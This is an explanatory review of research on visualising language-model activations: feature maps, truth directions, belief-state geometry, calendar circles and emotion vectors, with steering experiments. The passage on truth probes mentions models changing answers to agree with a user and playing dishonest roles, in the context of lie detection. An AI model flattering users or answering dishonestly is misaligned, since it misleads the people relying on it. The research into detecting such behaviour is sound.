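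White also checked how well the maps preserved neighbours. On the muscle map, about 32% of a caption's 200 nearest neighbours in the original space were still among its 200 nearest on the map, compared with 5% by chance. On the obligations map, the figure was about 22% of 480 neighbours, compared with 12% by chance. These neighbourhood sizes gave the best results. The clusters are therefore worth investigating, but a caption's exact position means little. The muscle result is more reliable than the layout because White could check the words in a cluster by reading the captions.

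In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) introduced a more direct counterpart to feature visualisation, in which one language model learns to describe an activation vector in words and another learns to reconstruct the vector from the description. In principle, such a system could caption every cell of an atlas. But a cell's average may be unlike any single activation vector, so it would be safer to describe several individual vectors from the cell as well as the average.

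### Mapping a whole dictionary of features

Other researchers map all the features of a sparse autoencoder, with one dot per feature. Anthropic found that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was near features for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) plotted 16,384 features from a Gemma model with UMAP and used a language model to name the clusters. Many of the features concerned programming, which the researchers think reflects the training data.

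An isolated dot on such a map is hard to interpret. In Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, features for formatting tokens and for phrases repeated in every chat lay far from the rest. Goodfire suggested that these features' vectors may be unusually long, or that the model may have memorised the repeated text, but did not test either explanation.

Maps like these seem to show that related features lie close together in activation space. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested this without relying on the map. They grouped about 16,000 features by how often they were active in the same 256-token stretch of text, ignoring their directions. On a t-SNE map of the directions, the features for code and mathematics formed one large region, which they call a lobe. They then trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction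 in the original space. Its performance was 74 standard deviations better than with random directions. The difference is almost certainly not due to chance, but with so many features, even a modest relationship could produce a gap this large.

Even when a map's overall pattern is real, the map can get individual neighbours wrong. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, found two features about music albums that were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the UMAP map. They added a second view, which covers the original space with overlapping balls, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. One node, at the border between food and animals, contained features for sugar, honey and bees.

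The labels can introduce errors of their own. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) built a zoomable map of 36,864 features from the small model SmolLM2. They asked a language model to describe each feature, then mapped the descriptions instead of the features' directions. Two dots are therefore close together if their descriptions are similar, even if the features' directions are not. In the passages they gave the language model, double angle brackets marked the word that activated the feature. Several descriptions include these brackets in the feature's meaning. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list placeholder markers made of the brackets among the concepts they discovered, but the brackets are more likely to be left over from the instructions.

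We can test a label by using it to make predictions. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, clustered features into 270 groups by how they responded to a wide range of tasks, without needing a flat layout. They described each group in words and used the descriptions to predict which new examples would activate it most. The predictions were better than those based on random groups, single neurons or keywords. Changing a group's activations also tended to change the model's output in the way the group's description implied. They considered totals of 10 to 300 groups, so the best number may be higher than 270.

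For images, the closest successor to the atlas is a map of 32,000 features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) coloured each dot by how much its feature contributed to each of three tasks: classifying an image, outlining objects, and estimating depth. Classification used features from all over the map, while the other two tasks used smaller regions. In the original space, too, the 100 most important features for each task were more similar to one another than randomly chosen features were.

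Some of the features that mattered for classification were active everywhere in an image except on the object. Someone who looked only at the patches that activated such a feature would see background and would probably mislabel the feature.

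## What do two-dimensional views show inside language models?

A language model produces one activation vector per token at every layer, and a map can show only a selection of them. A researcher has to choose a token position, a layer and a place within the layer, and decide whether to average the vectors. These choices can affect the map as much as the choice between PCA and UMAP.

### Which vectors to plot

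In the models discussed here, a token's vector can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for "Paris" in "Paris is in Japan" can't reflect the mistake, which comes later. Researchers who want one vector for a whole statement therefore usually take it from the end, but even there, moving by one token can change the plot. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) plotted vectors for true and false statements about cities. The leading PCA axes separated true statements from false ones when the vectors came from the full stop. When they came from the word before it, the axes sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that all those ending in "China" sat together whether or not they were true.

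The choice of layer matters because the vector changes as it passes through the network. Ning and colleagues focus on the middle blocks of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, where earlier research suggests models build and refine their features. They found no agreed definition of "middle" and admit that their boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

Each block rescales a copy of the residual stream, passes it to attention, and adds the result to the stream. It then does the same with the MLP. Ning and colleagues recorded vectors at six points in each block: both rescaled copies, both outputs, and the stream after each addition. Each output is one component's contribution to the running total in the stream.

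They used passages from books written before 1919, with 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA-7B, or 131,072 tokens for each model. That is too many dots to read, so for most of the PCA plots they fitted the axes to all the vectors but plotted only averages. Averaging over passages leaves one dot per position and layer and mostly cancels out differences in wording. Averaging over positions leaves one dot per passage and layer.

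It isn't certain which GPT-2 model the paper used. The paper names GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, but it numbers the blocks from 0 to 11, and the smallest GPT-2 has 12. The smallest is more likely, because the plots of vector length go directly from block 11 to the rescaling step at the end of the network. If the paper did use GPT-2 Large, the blocks it calls "middle", 2 to 8, would all be in the first quarter of the model.

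### Very long vectors at the first token

The unusually long vectors at the first token, which can dominate a PCA plot, appeared in the middle blocks of both models. When Ning and colleagues fed in each token in LLaMA's vocabulary by itself as the first token, the great majority produced a very long vector, so the special marker that always starts LLaMA's texts isn't the cause.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced the extra length to a few entries of the vector. In LLaMA-2-7B, these are always the same two of the vector's 4,096 entries. In one example, the two largest values were 2,622 and 1,547, while the median size was 0.2.

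The squares of those two values sum to about 9.3 million. If the other entries typically have a size of 0.4, the squares for an ordinary token sum to about 655. In a passage of 2,048 tokens, two of the more than eight million entries would then account for about 87% of the total squared length.

The resulting far-off dot is nearly constant across texts, though it can be mistaken for a finding about one of them. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four largest entries in LLaMA-2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set those entries to their averages over 100 passages, accuracy stayed at 69%. The model depends on these numbers, but they carry almost no information about the passage.

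Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out where the numbers come from. In LLaMA-2-7B, the MLP in the second block adds them to the stream, which carries them through the middle of the network until the MLP in the second-to-last block adds roughly their opposites. For an affected entry $k$, the early MLP's output is approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s^{\top}h)^2,$$

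where $h$ is the rescaled input, $s$ is a direction that all the affected entries share, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. When an input lines up with $s$, all these entries jump together in a fixed ratio. The example from LLaMA-2-7B fits this. Its four largest values seem to be two pairs from two tokens, 2,622 with 1,547 and 802 with 477, and both ratios are about 1.7. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger further, to a single entry of the MLP's input that has to pass a threshold.

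Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with the rescaling steps arranged differently, which suppressed the huge values without making the models worse at predicting text. So models don't have to develop these values, even though removing them from a finished model may make it collapse.

To keep these vectors from hiding everything else, Ning and colleagues either left out the first position or scaled every vector to length 1. Leaving out the first position didn't help with the Qwen model described earlier, and it may not be enough for others. Sun, Chen and colleagues found huge values at the first full stop or line break in LLaMA-2-7B, and at words such as "and" and "of" in some other models. Checking the lengths of all the vectors before fitting any axes is safer.

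### Separate regions for attention and MLP outputs

Ning and colleagues found that attention and MLP outputs, recorded before the model adds them to the stream, occupy separate regions on PCA plots of the middle blocks. They saw this in both models and consider the finding new. The plots show averages, which can make groups look more distinct than they are, but a UMAP plot of 500,000 individual vectors also had separate regions. That plot was based on the angles between vectors, so their lengths did not affect it.

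The separation appeared in every UMAP run. Some of the LLaMA maps also had a few stray dots so far out that everything else shrank into a small patch. Ning and colleagues looked for the strays in 15 passages and found them in two. One passage had a single stray among 90,068 vectors, the MLP output for a full stop after "Russian Pancakes". The other had 137, all attention outputs from one block and nearly all for a vertical-bar character. The strays from the two passages almost coincided on the map, although a vector from one was nearly perpendicular to a vector from the other (their cosine was about 0.08). When Ning and colleagues fitted UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000, extreme strays appeared nearly every time, and a day of adjusting the settings didn't get rid of them.

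The two regions are probably real, but their meaning is less clear. Attention and the MLP have separate weights, and each may add nearly the same vector to the stream whatever the text. That would be enough to produce two regions, especially as the PCA was uncentred. One could test this by subtracting each component's average output and checking whether the regions remain. Mapping an untrained model would also help, as it did for the digit clusters in MNIST networks.

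### Position and depth

GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's vector at the start. For each position, Ning and colleagues averaged the middle-block vectors over passages and layers, so that mainly the effect of position remained. They then plotted all 15 pairs of the first six PCA axes. The dots formed smooth loops and waves in order of position.

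The plots of GPT-2's position vectors show a helix from different sides. If position $t$ lies at $(\cos\omega t,\ \sin\omega t,\ ct)$, a plot of the first two coordinates is a circle, and a plot of the first and third is a wave. GPT-2's curve needs more than three dimensions, since all 15 plots showed a clear pattern. Ning and colleagues credit the discovery of the helix to Scherlis in 2022 and Yedidia in 2023. We can check for the helix without running any text through the model, because the position vectors are among its weights.

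LLaMA-7B has no such vectors. It marks position by rotating some of the vectors inside attention by an amount that depends on where the token is. In its plots, a long tail of early positions leads into a dense cloud of later ones. Ning and colleagues can't tell whether this comes from the rotations or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the text gets longer. The second explanation doesn't require the model to encode position. If attention simply averaged over all the tokens so far, the tenth token would move the average a tenth of the way toward itself, and the thousandth only a thousandth of the way, so early positions would be farther apart than later ones.

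When Ning and colleagues plotted the whole network, the dots crossed the plane in order of layer. We should expect some such path from the design alone, because each block adds to the vector it receives. The path is therefore not, by itself, evidence of the model's reasoning. Suppose a vector starts with length 1 and each block adds a meaningless vector of length 1, at right angles to everything so far. After ten blocks, the result has a cosine of 0.95 with the vector after nine blocks and 0.30 with the starting vector. A plot would again put neighbouring layers close together. To learn something about a particular text, we would have to compare its path with those of other texts.

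### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark's plots are among the best known of any language model. They wrote simple statements, half true and half false, in fixed patterns such as "The city of Paris is in France", "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". To find where to look in LLaMA-2, they ran it on a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced the vector at one token and one layer with the corresponding vector from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". If this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that vector mattered to the answer. One group of such vectors was at the statement's last word and full stop.

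Marks and Tegmark used PCA to plot language-model activations at the full stop ending each statement, and true and false statements formed separate groups. PCA doesn't use the true/false labels, so this is better evidence than a separation along an axis fitted to those labels. But Marks and Tegmark had designed each set of statements to vary in little except truth. In ordinary text, where topic and style vary much more, the first two axes would probably not separate true statements from false ones.

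The axis that separated true from false statements in one set often did so in the other sets, but not always. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from true and false "smaller than" statements. In one of the model's layers, the axis separating true from false statements about cities was perpendicular to the axis for their negations. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, how closely two words are associated, was involved.

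| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

The arrow from false to true points along (1, 1) for the plain statements and (1, −1) for the negated ones, so the two arrows are perpendicular. If association moves the vector three times as far as truth does, the arrows become (1, 3) and (1, −3), which have a cosine of −0.8 and point in nearly opposite directions. If truth moves it three times as far as association does, the cosine is 0.8 and the arrows nearly align. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the arrows went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned between the early and late layers.

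Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured this change in Llama-3.1-8B in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. At layer 7, a direction that flips with the word "not" explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and one that doesn't flip explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the second explained more. They also trained probes on plain statements about cities. Between layers 4 and 10, these probes classified almost all plain statements correctly and almost all negated ones incorrectly. A plot from one of those layers would have shown two clean groups separated along an axis that didn't represent truth.

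Marks and Tegmark had partly guarded against such mistakes. They trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, and these probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. The model therefore represents something beyond plausibility. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate at classifying statements about Spanish translations as true or false.

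True and false statements don't separate as well when they are harder. Poulis and colleagues used statements about lists, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. They plotted the vectors with a probe's direction as one axis, and the true and false statements were almost completely mixed. Yet the probe had an AUROC of 0.82, which means it had an 82% chance of scoring a random true statement above a random false one, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the groups was real but too weak to see in the plot. If the scores for each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.82 puts their centres only about 1.3 standard deviations apart, so we should expect heavy overlap. Longer lists also make statements longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

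The wording of the prompt also affects the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

How far truth directions appear to generalise depends on the test. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on statements joined by "and" or "or" and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested harder cases on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes generalised well between definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user or when the user had asked it to play a dishonest person.

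A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a general direction exists, even though training on one kind may not find it. Ying and colleagues also found that the ordinary angle between two probes predicted only moderately well whether one would work on the other's data ($R^2$ = 0.56). When they gave more weight to directions in which the data vary, $R^2$ rose to 0.98. The vectors have 8,192 entries but vary in fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so most of a probe's weights can differ without affecting its output.

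The cases in which the probes failed matter most for lie detection. The neat separation of statements about cities into two groups along one axis is poor evidence that the same axis would reveal when a model is flattering its user.

### A fractal predicted in advance

Researchers noticed the patterns described so far in plots, then tried to explain them. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead first calculated what shape a model's activations should form, then looked for it.

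Suppose a machine has three hidden states and prints A, B or C at each step. An observer who sees only the letters can at best keep track of three probabilities, one for each state. These add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The point is the observer's belief state, and each new letter $x$ moves it according to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

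Here $\eta$ is the row of three probabilities. The table $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of printing $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

In the process that Shai, Marzen and colleagues used, each of the three states produces one letter more often than the others. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief starts in the middle, at (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). After an A, it becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and if a B follows, it becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each letter maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted one nearer a corner. The next letter shrinks the result again, and the points that an observer can reach form a fractal.

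Researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next letter without showing it the hidden states of the process that generated the letters. For every possible input, they calculated the correct belief about those hidden states. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 entries in the transformer's residual stream that best reproduced these beliefs. When plotted, the sums formed the predicted fractal.

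The controls are important because the researchers fitted the projection to known answers. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about equally well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every dot fell to the centre of the triangle, because a regression that finds no relationship predicts the average. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

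This doesn't yet show that the model represents beliefs about hidden states. In this process, the chance that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of the first state, so the belief contains the same information as the next-letter probabilities, which the model has to produce anyway. To separate the two, Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a model on a second process, in which many of the 36 possible beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the projected vectors matched distances between beliefs well ($R^2$ = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly ($R^2$ = 0.31).

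In the second result, the predicted arrangement appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers, not in any single layer. The theory allows for this, because a model can drop distinctions it no longer needs before the last layer. But joining the layers weakens the evidence, because it gives the regression many more numbers with which to match only 36 positions. The researchers ran the held-out and shuffled tests on the first process, and those tests would be useful here too.

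Predicting a shape in advance makes the evidence stronger because a researcher is less likely to succeed by accident. Six PCA axes can be paired in 15 ways, so a model with 32 blocks gives 480 views. If a striking pattern turns up by chance in one view in a hundred, someone who looks at them all will find about five, and can probably think of an explanation for each. A chance match with the fractal was far less likely because the theory specified both the outline and where each input should land within it. A smooth blob, or the right outline with the inputs in the wrong places, would have counted against the theory.

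### Several beliefs at once

Real text depends on many hidden things at once, such as the topic, the language and the speaker's mood. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) imitated this by combining the outputs of five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into single tokens. A model would need $3^5-1=242$ dimensions to track every combination, but only ten to track the processes separately, with two for each.

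After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance, close to the smaller prediction. The main model's stream had only 120 entries, too few to hold all 242 dimensions, but a model with 480 gave similar results. The researchers found the plane for each process by varying that process while holding the other four fixed. The planes were nearly perpendicular, and each showed the shape the theory predicted. An ordinary PCA plot of the same model would show only two of about ten dimensions and might not match any of the five planes.

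Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language, generated by a Gemma model while steering it along one of eight unrelated feature directions. Jerpelea arranged the eight in a ring and gave the steering a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring direction at each token. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model on the text alone. A linear fit to the smaller model's activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

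Jerpelea also averaged the model's vectors for each of the eight directions and plotted the averages with PCA. They formed a ring in the right order, but Jerpelea recognised that this could be an artefact. Just after a switch, the model's activations may still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbour on the ring. Each average would then include some activations that reflect neighbouring directions, and that alone can produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the PCA plot.

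Jerpelea then searched for a plane in which the averages formed a ring in the right order. The best fit explained 38% of the variance among them. Eight points can be arranged around a ring in 2,520 orders, and the true order fitted best. In two comparison models with no exposure to the ring, the true order fitted about as well as the average order. So the ring is probably real, but it is faint. The mean over all 2,520 orders is always two-sevenths, or about 29%, so the true order explains only nine percentage points more of the variance than a typical wrong one.

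## Does the network use the patterns that the plots show?

Jerpelea's faint ring was probably present in the model's activations, but the model may not have used it. A pattern can be large and real without affecting the output, because later layers respond to only some directions in activation space.

In the toy network, changing the first layer's activations along one direction has no effect on the second layer. Neuron D has weights 1, 2 and −1, and neuron E has weights 0.5, 1 and 1. The activation vectors [2, 0, 1.5] and [0, 1, 1.5] are 2.24 units apart, but D outputs 0.5 and E outputs 2.5 for both. Any change along (−2, 1, 0) leaves both outputs the same. If a thousand inputs formed two clusters separated along that direction, a PCA plot of the first layer would show both clusters and a probe could tell them apart perfectly, but the second layer's outputs would not depend on which cluster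 an input was in.

To test whether the network uses a pattern, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. They can steer the network or replace all or part of an activation vector with values from another input, as Marks and Tegmark did with "Chicago" and "Toronto". Both methods are more direct than changing the input, for example by pasting a baseball into a photograph.

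If pushing the activations along a direction changes the output, later layers respond to that direction. The network may still not rely on it in ordinary use, because researchers can push activations further than any real input would. So it helps to know how far they pushed the activations, and what a push of the same size in another direction would have done.

### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. Days of the week are a natural candidate. They fit a circle better than a line, which would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though they are adjacent. A circle is two-dimensional, so a plot in the right plane can show all of it.

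Engels and colleagues started from sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, a mid-sized language model. An autoencoder could describe a circle with two features, but it would often need both at once, and training penalises using several features together. So it tends to learn many features that point in different directions around the circle, each similar to its neighbours. The researchers therefore grouped features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results with PCA.

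In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, another did so for the months, and a third for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles were usually clearest on the second and third PCA axes, because the first axis mostly measured how strongly the group was active. A standard plot of the first two axes might not have shown them.

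A circle could appear by accident among 1,000 groups, so Engels and colleagues scored how hard it was to split each GPT-2 group's plane into simpler features. For example, latitude and longitude can be split if they vary independently, and dog breeds can be split because only one is active at a time. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th hardest to split. These ranks make an accident less likely, but the scores measure only the activations, not how the model uses them.

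The task was calendar arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven durations give 49 prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations give 144. Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125 of them correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give (7 and 12), even though its activations for days and months also form circles. It may use the circles for something else, such as continuing a list of days, but someone who saw only a plot of its activations could easily have concluded that it could do the arithmetic.

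### Moving the state around the circle

To intervene, Engels and colleagues first had to locate the circle in the activations for the day named in the prompt. They kept the first five PCA axes and fitted a probe that sends day number $a$ to the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{7}\right).$$

They then replaced this point with another day's point and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts. If the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and they replace Monday's point with Thursday's, the answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

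In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector, especially for days. It usually worked better than copying all five PCA axes from another prompt and leaving the rest alone, probably because the rest still carried information about the original day. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt, so changing it at its original position after that had little effect.

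The probe used the correct answers to find its plane, so the autoencoder's plane is a better test of the circle in the original plot. In layer 8 of Mistral, moving the point in the autoencoder's plane made the new answer about 7 times as likely as the old one, on a geometric average, compared with 13 times for the probe's plane. But when the same two planes were used in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane made the new answer about 10 times as likely as the old one, while the probe's plane left the two about equally likely. The probe's plane seems to be only an approximation of what the autoencoder found.

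They also moved the point to places where no day lies, both inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle and much less on the distance from the centre. In a later layer, phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" landed slightly towards Monday, and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday. So positions between the days also appear to have meaning.

### The circle is not a clock

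*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition to calculate with days and months, rather than turning around the circle. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Small transformers trained only on this kind of arithmetic do something similar to turning around the circle.

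The first clue was where the circles occur. The model combines the month and the duration at the last token, in layer 18. A circle of months is easy to find at the token that names the month, but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition.

They then copied part of the model's state from one kind of question into another. When they copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and across many swaps it was about as accurate as it normally is on months. When they copied the state for a question about months into an addition problem, the model gave the sum in over 60% of cases and never named a month. For six months after August, it answered 14 or 114, and they counted 114 as correct too. The state also differed between a sum of 3 and a sum of 15,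 although both mean March.

The model still uses circles, but different ones from those in the plots of months. It represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. The numbers 4 and 14 fall at the same point on the circle with period 10, but at different points on the circle with period 20. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

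This is compatible with the earlier experiment. Moving the point around the circle changes which month the model starts from, and the model can then turn that month into a number and add. The addition happens outside the month circle, but a plot of the months would look the same if it happened on the circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, so counting back from July might work differently. They also had to make the number circles ten times their usual size to steer the answers, which suggests that other parts of the state carry the sum too.

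### Straight lines across a curved pattern

The circle of answers that appears in the later layers has a more direct effect on the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, 2026) averaged the activation vectors in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B for each of the seven possible answers and fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages. They then moved the state from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

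Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any day. This happens because the straight line passes through a region near the centre that ordinary activations don't reach. If the days lay on a perfect circle of radius 1, the line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre.

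Wurgaft and colleagues also measured how much the answer probabilities differed from those the model produces without intervention. The difference was about three times as large on the straight line as on the curve, for both days and months. In a reverse test, they chose a natural sequence of answer probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting path resembled the curve much more than a straight line does.

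Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so we should expect some match between activations and answers. The comparison still matters for reading plots, because most steering moves activations in a straight line by adding a vector. An arrow drawn from one cluster to another may cross a region where the model's activations never normally fall, and the model's behaviour there may be weak evidence about either cluster.

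### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can calculate where each day should lie because days have a known order. Emotions don't, but psychologists have long described them with two main dimensions: valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for these dimensions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

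The researchers asked the model to write 205,200 stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual-stream vectors in each one from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed from these vectors the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text.

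A PCA plot of the 171 vectors looks much like the psychologists' diagram. The first axis runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second separates serene or reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, position on the first axis correlated with pleasantness at 0.81, and position on the second correlated with arousal at 0.66.

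The two axes account for 26% and 15% of the variance according to the caption, but Hollowell (2026) notes in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* that labels elsewhere in the study give 27% and 14%. With either pair of figures, the plot shows about 41% of the variance among the averages.

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the arrangement surprising, since even a simple model of word meanings might produce something similar. They treat the arrangement as a check that the vectors represent emotions, and rely on steering to show that the vectors affect the model's behavior.

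### What the preference test steered

In one of these tests, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities. The 64 activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and the model saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. The researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players. They also measured how strongly each activity activated each emotion vector. Activities that activated "blissful" more tended to score higher ($r$ = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more tended to score lower ($r$ = −0.74).

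These correlations could arise without the emotion vectors influencing the model's choices. To test whether they do, Sofroniew and colleagues steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, adding each to the activations at the tokens that described half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some rival would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 emotions, the more positively a vector had correlated with preference, the more steering with it tended to raise the scores ($r$ = 0.85).

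This is good evidence that the vectors can influence the model's choices, and the pattern across emotions makes it hard to attribute the result to general disruption. However, the researchers chose the 35 emotions to cover strongly positive and negative correlations, which tends to produce a higher $r$ than a random selection. The changes were also large, at half the average length of the residual stream. And since the researchers added the vectors to the activity descriptions, the "hostile" vector may have worked partly by making an activity seem hostile.

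The result is weaker evidence about the plot, because the steering used the vectors for individual emotions, not the plot's axes. About 59% of the total squared length of the 171 vectors lies outside the plotted plane. The "blissful" vector might change preferences through its position on the pleasantness axis, through something specific to bliss that the plot leaves out, or through both. One could test this by steering separately with the part of each vector inside the plane and the part outside it.

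### Steering along pleasantness and arousal

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the axes themselves in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, which studied Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen models. They computed vectors for 27 emotions from a large collection of labelled texts and applied PCA. In Llama, the first axis correlated with the model's own ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at up to 0.89. No single axis had a correlation with arousal above 0.54. They therefore used the ratings to combine several PCA axes into two perpendicular directions, one for pleasantness and one for arousal.

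The researchers then steered the model in 12 directions around this plane while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, and a separate program rated the tone of each answer from 1 to 5.

| Steering towards | Change in pleasantness | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| More pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Less pleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| More aroused | Very small | +0.50 |
| Less aroused | Very small | −0.16 |

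Steering along the pleasantness direction changed pleasantness, as expected. The evidence for the arousal direction is weaker, because steering towards pleasantness raised arousal almost as much as steering towards arousal did. Sun and colleagues attribute this to language itself, since people rate both very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones. In their other experiments, steering in random directions had little effect, so the results probably depend on the specific directions used.

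So a plane of pleasantness and arousal can control the tone of a model's writing. But this plane was fitted to ratings, and a plot of the first two PCA axes would have captured arousal poorly.

### What replications on Gemma reproduced

Hollowell followed Anthropic's procedure as closely as possible on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. He used 205,200 new stories, also written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first two axes accounted for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, very close to the original figures. The first axis correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness, and this held across layers and for smaller sets of emotions.

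The second axis had a correlation of 0.67 with arousal, slightly higher than in Claude, but Hollowell doesn't count this as a replication. When Hollowell fitted PCA to only the 45 emotions with human ratings, arousal no longer lined up with the second axis. The third axis explained 11.6% of the variance, almost as much as the second, so PCA can easily mix the two.

Much of the arrangement was already present before the first layer, in the fixed vectors that represent the words. Their first axis had a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness, but the correlation for arousal was only 0.18. Hollowell also found that emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same words in ordinary text ($r$ = 0.907). This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction give similar readings on almost any text.

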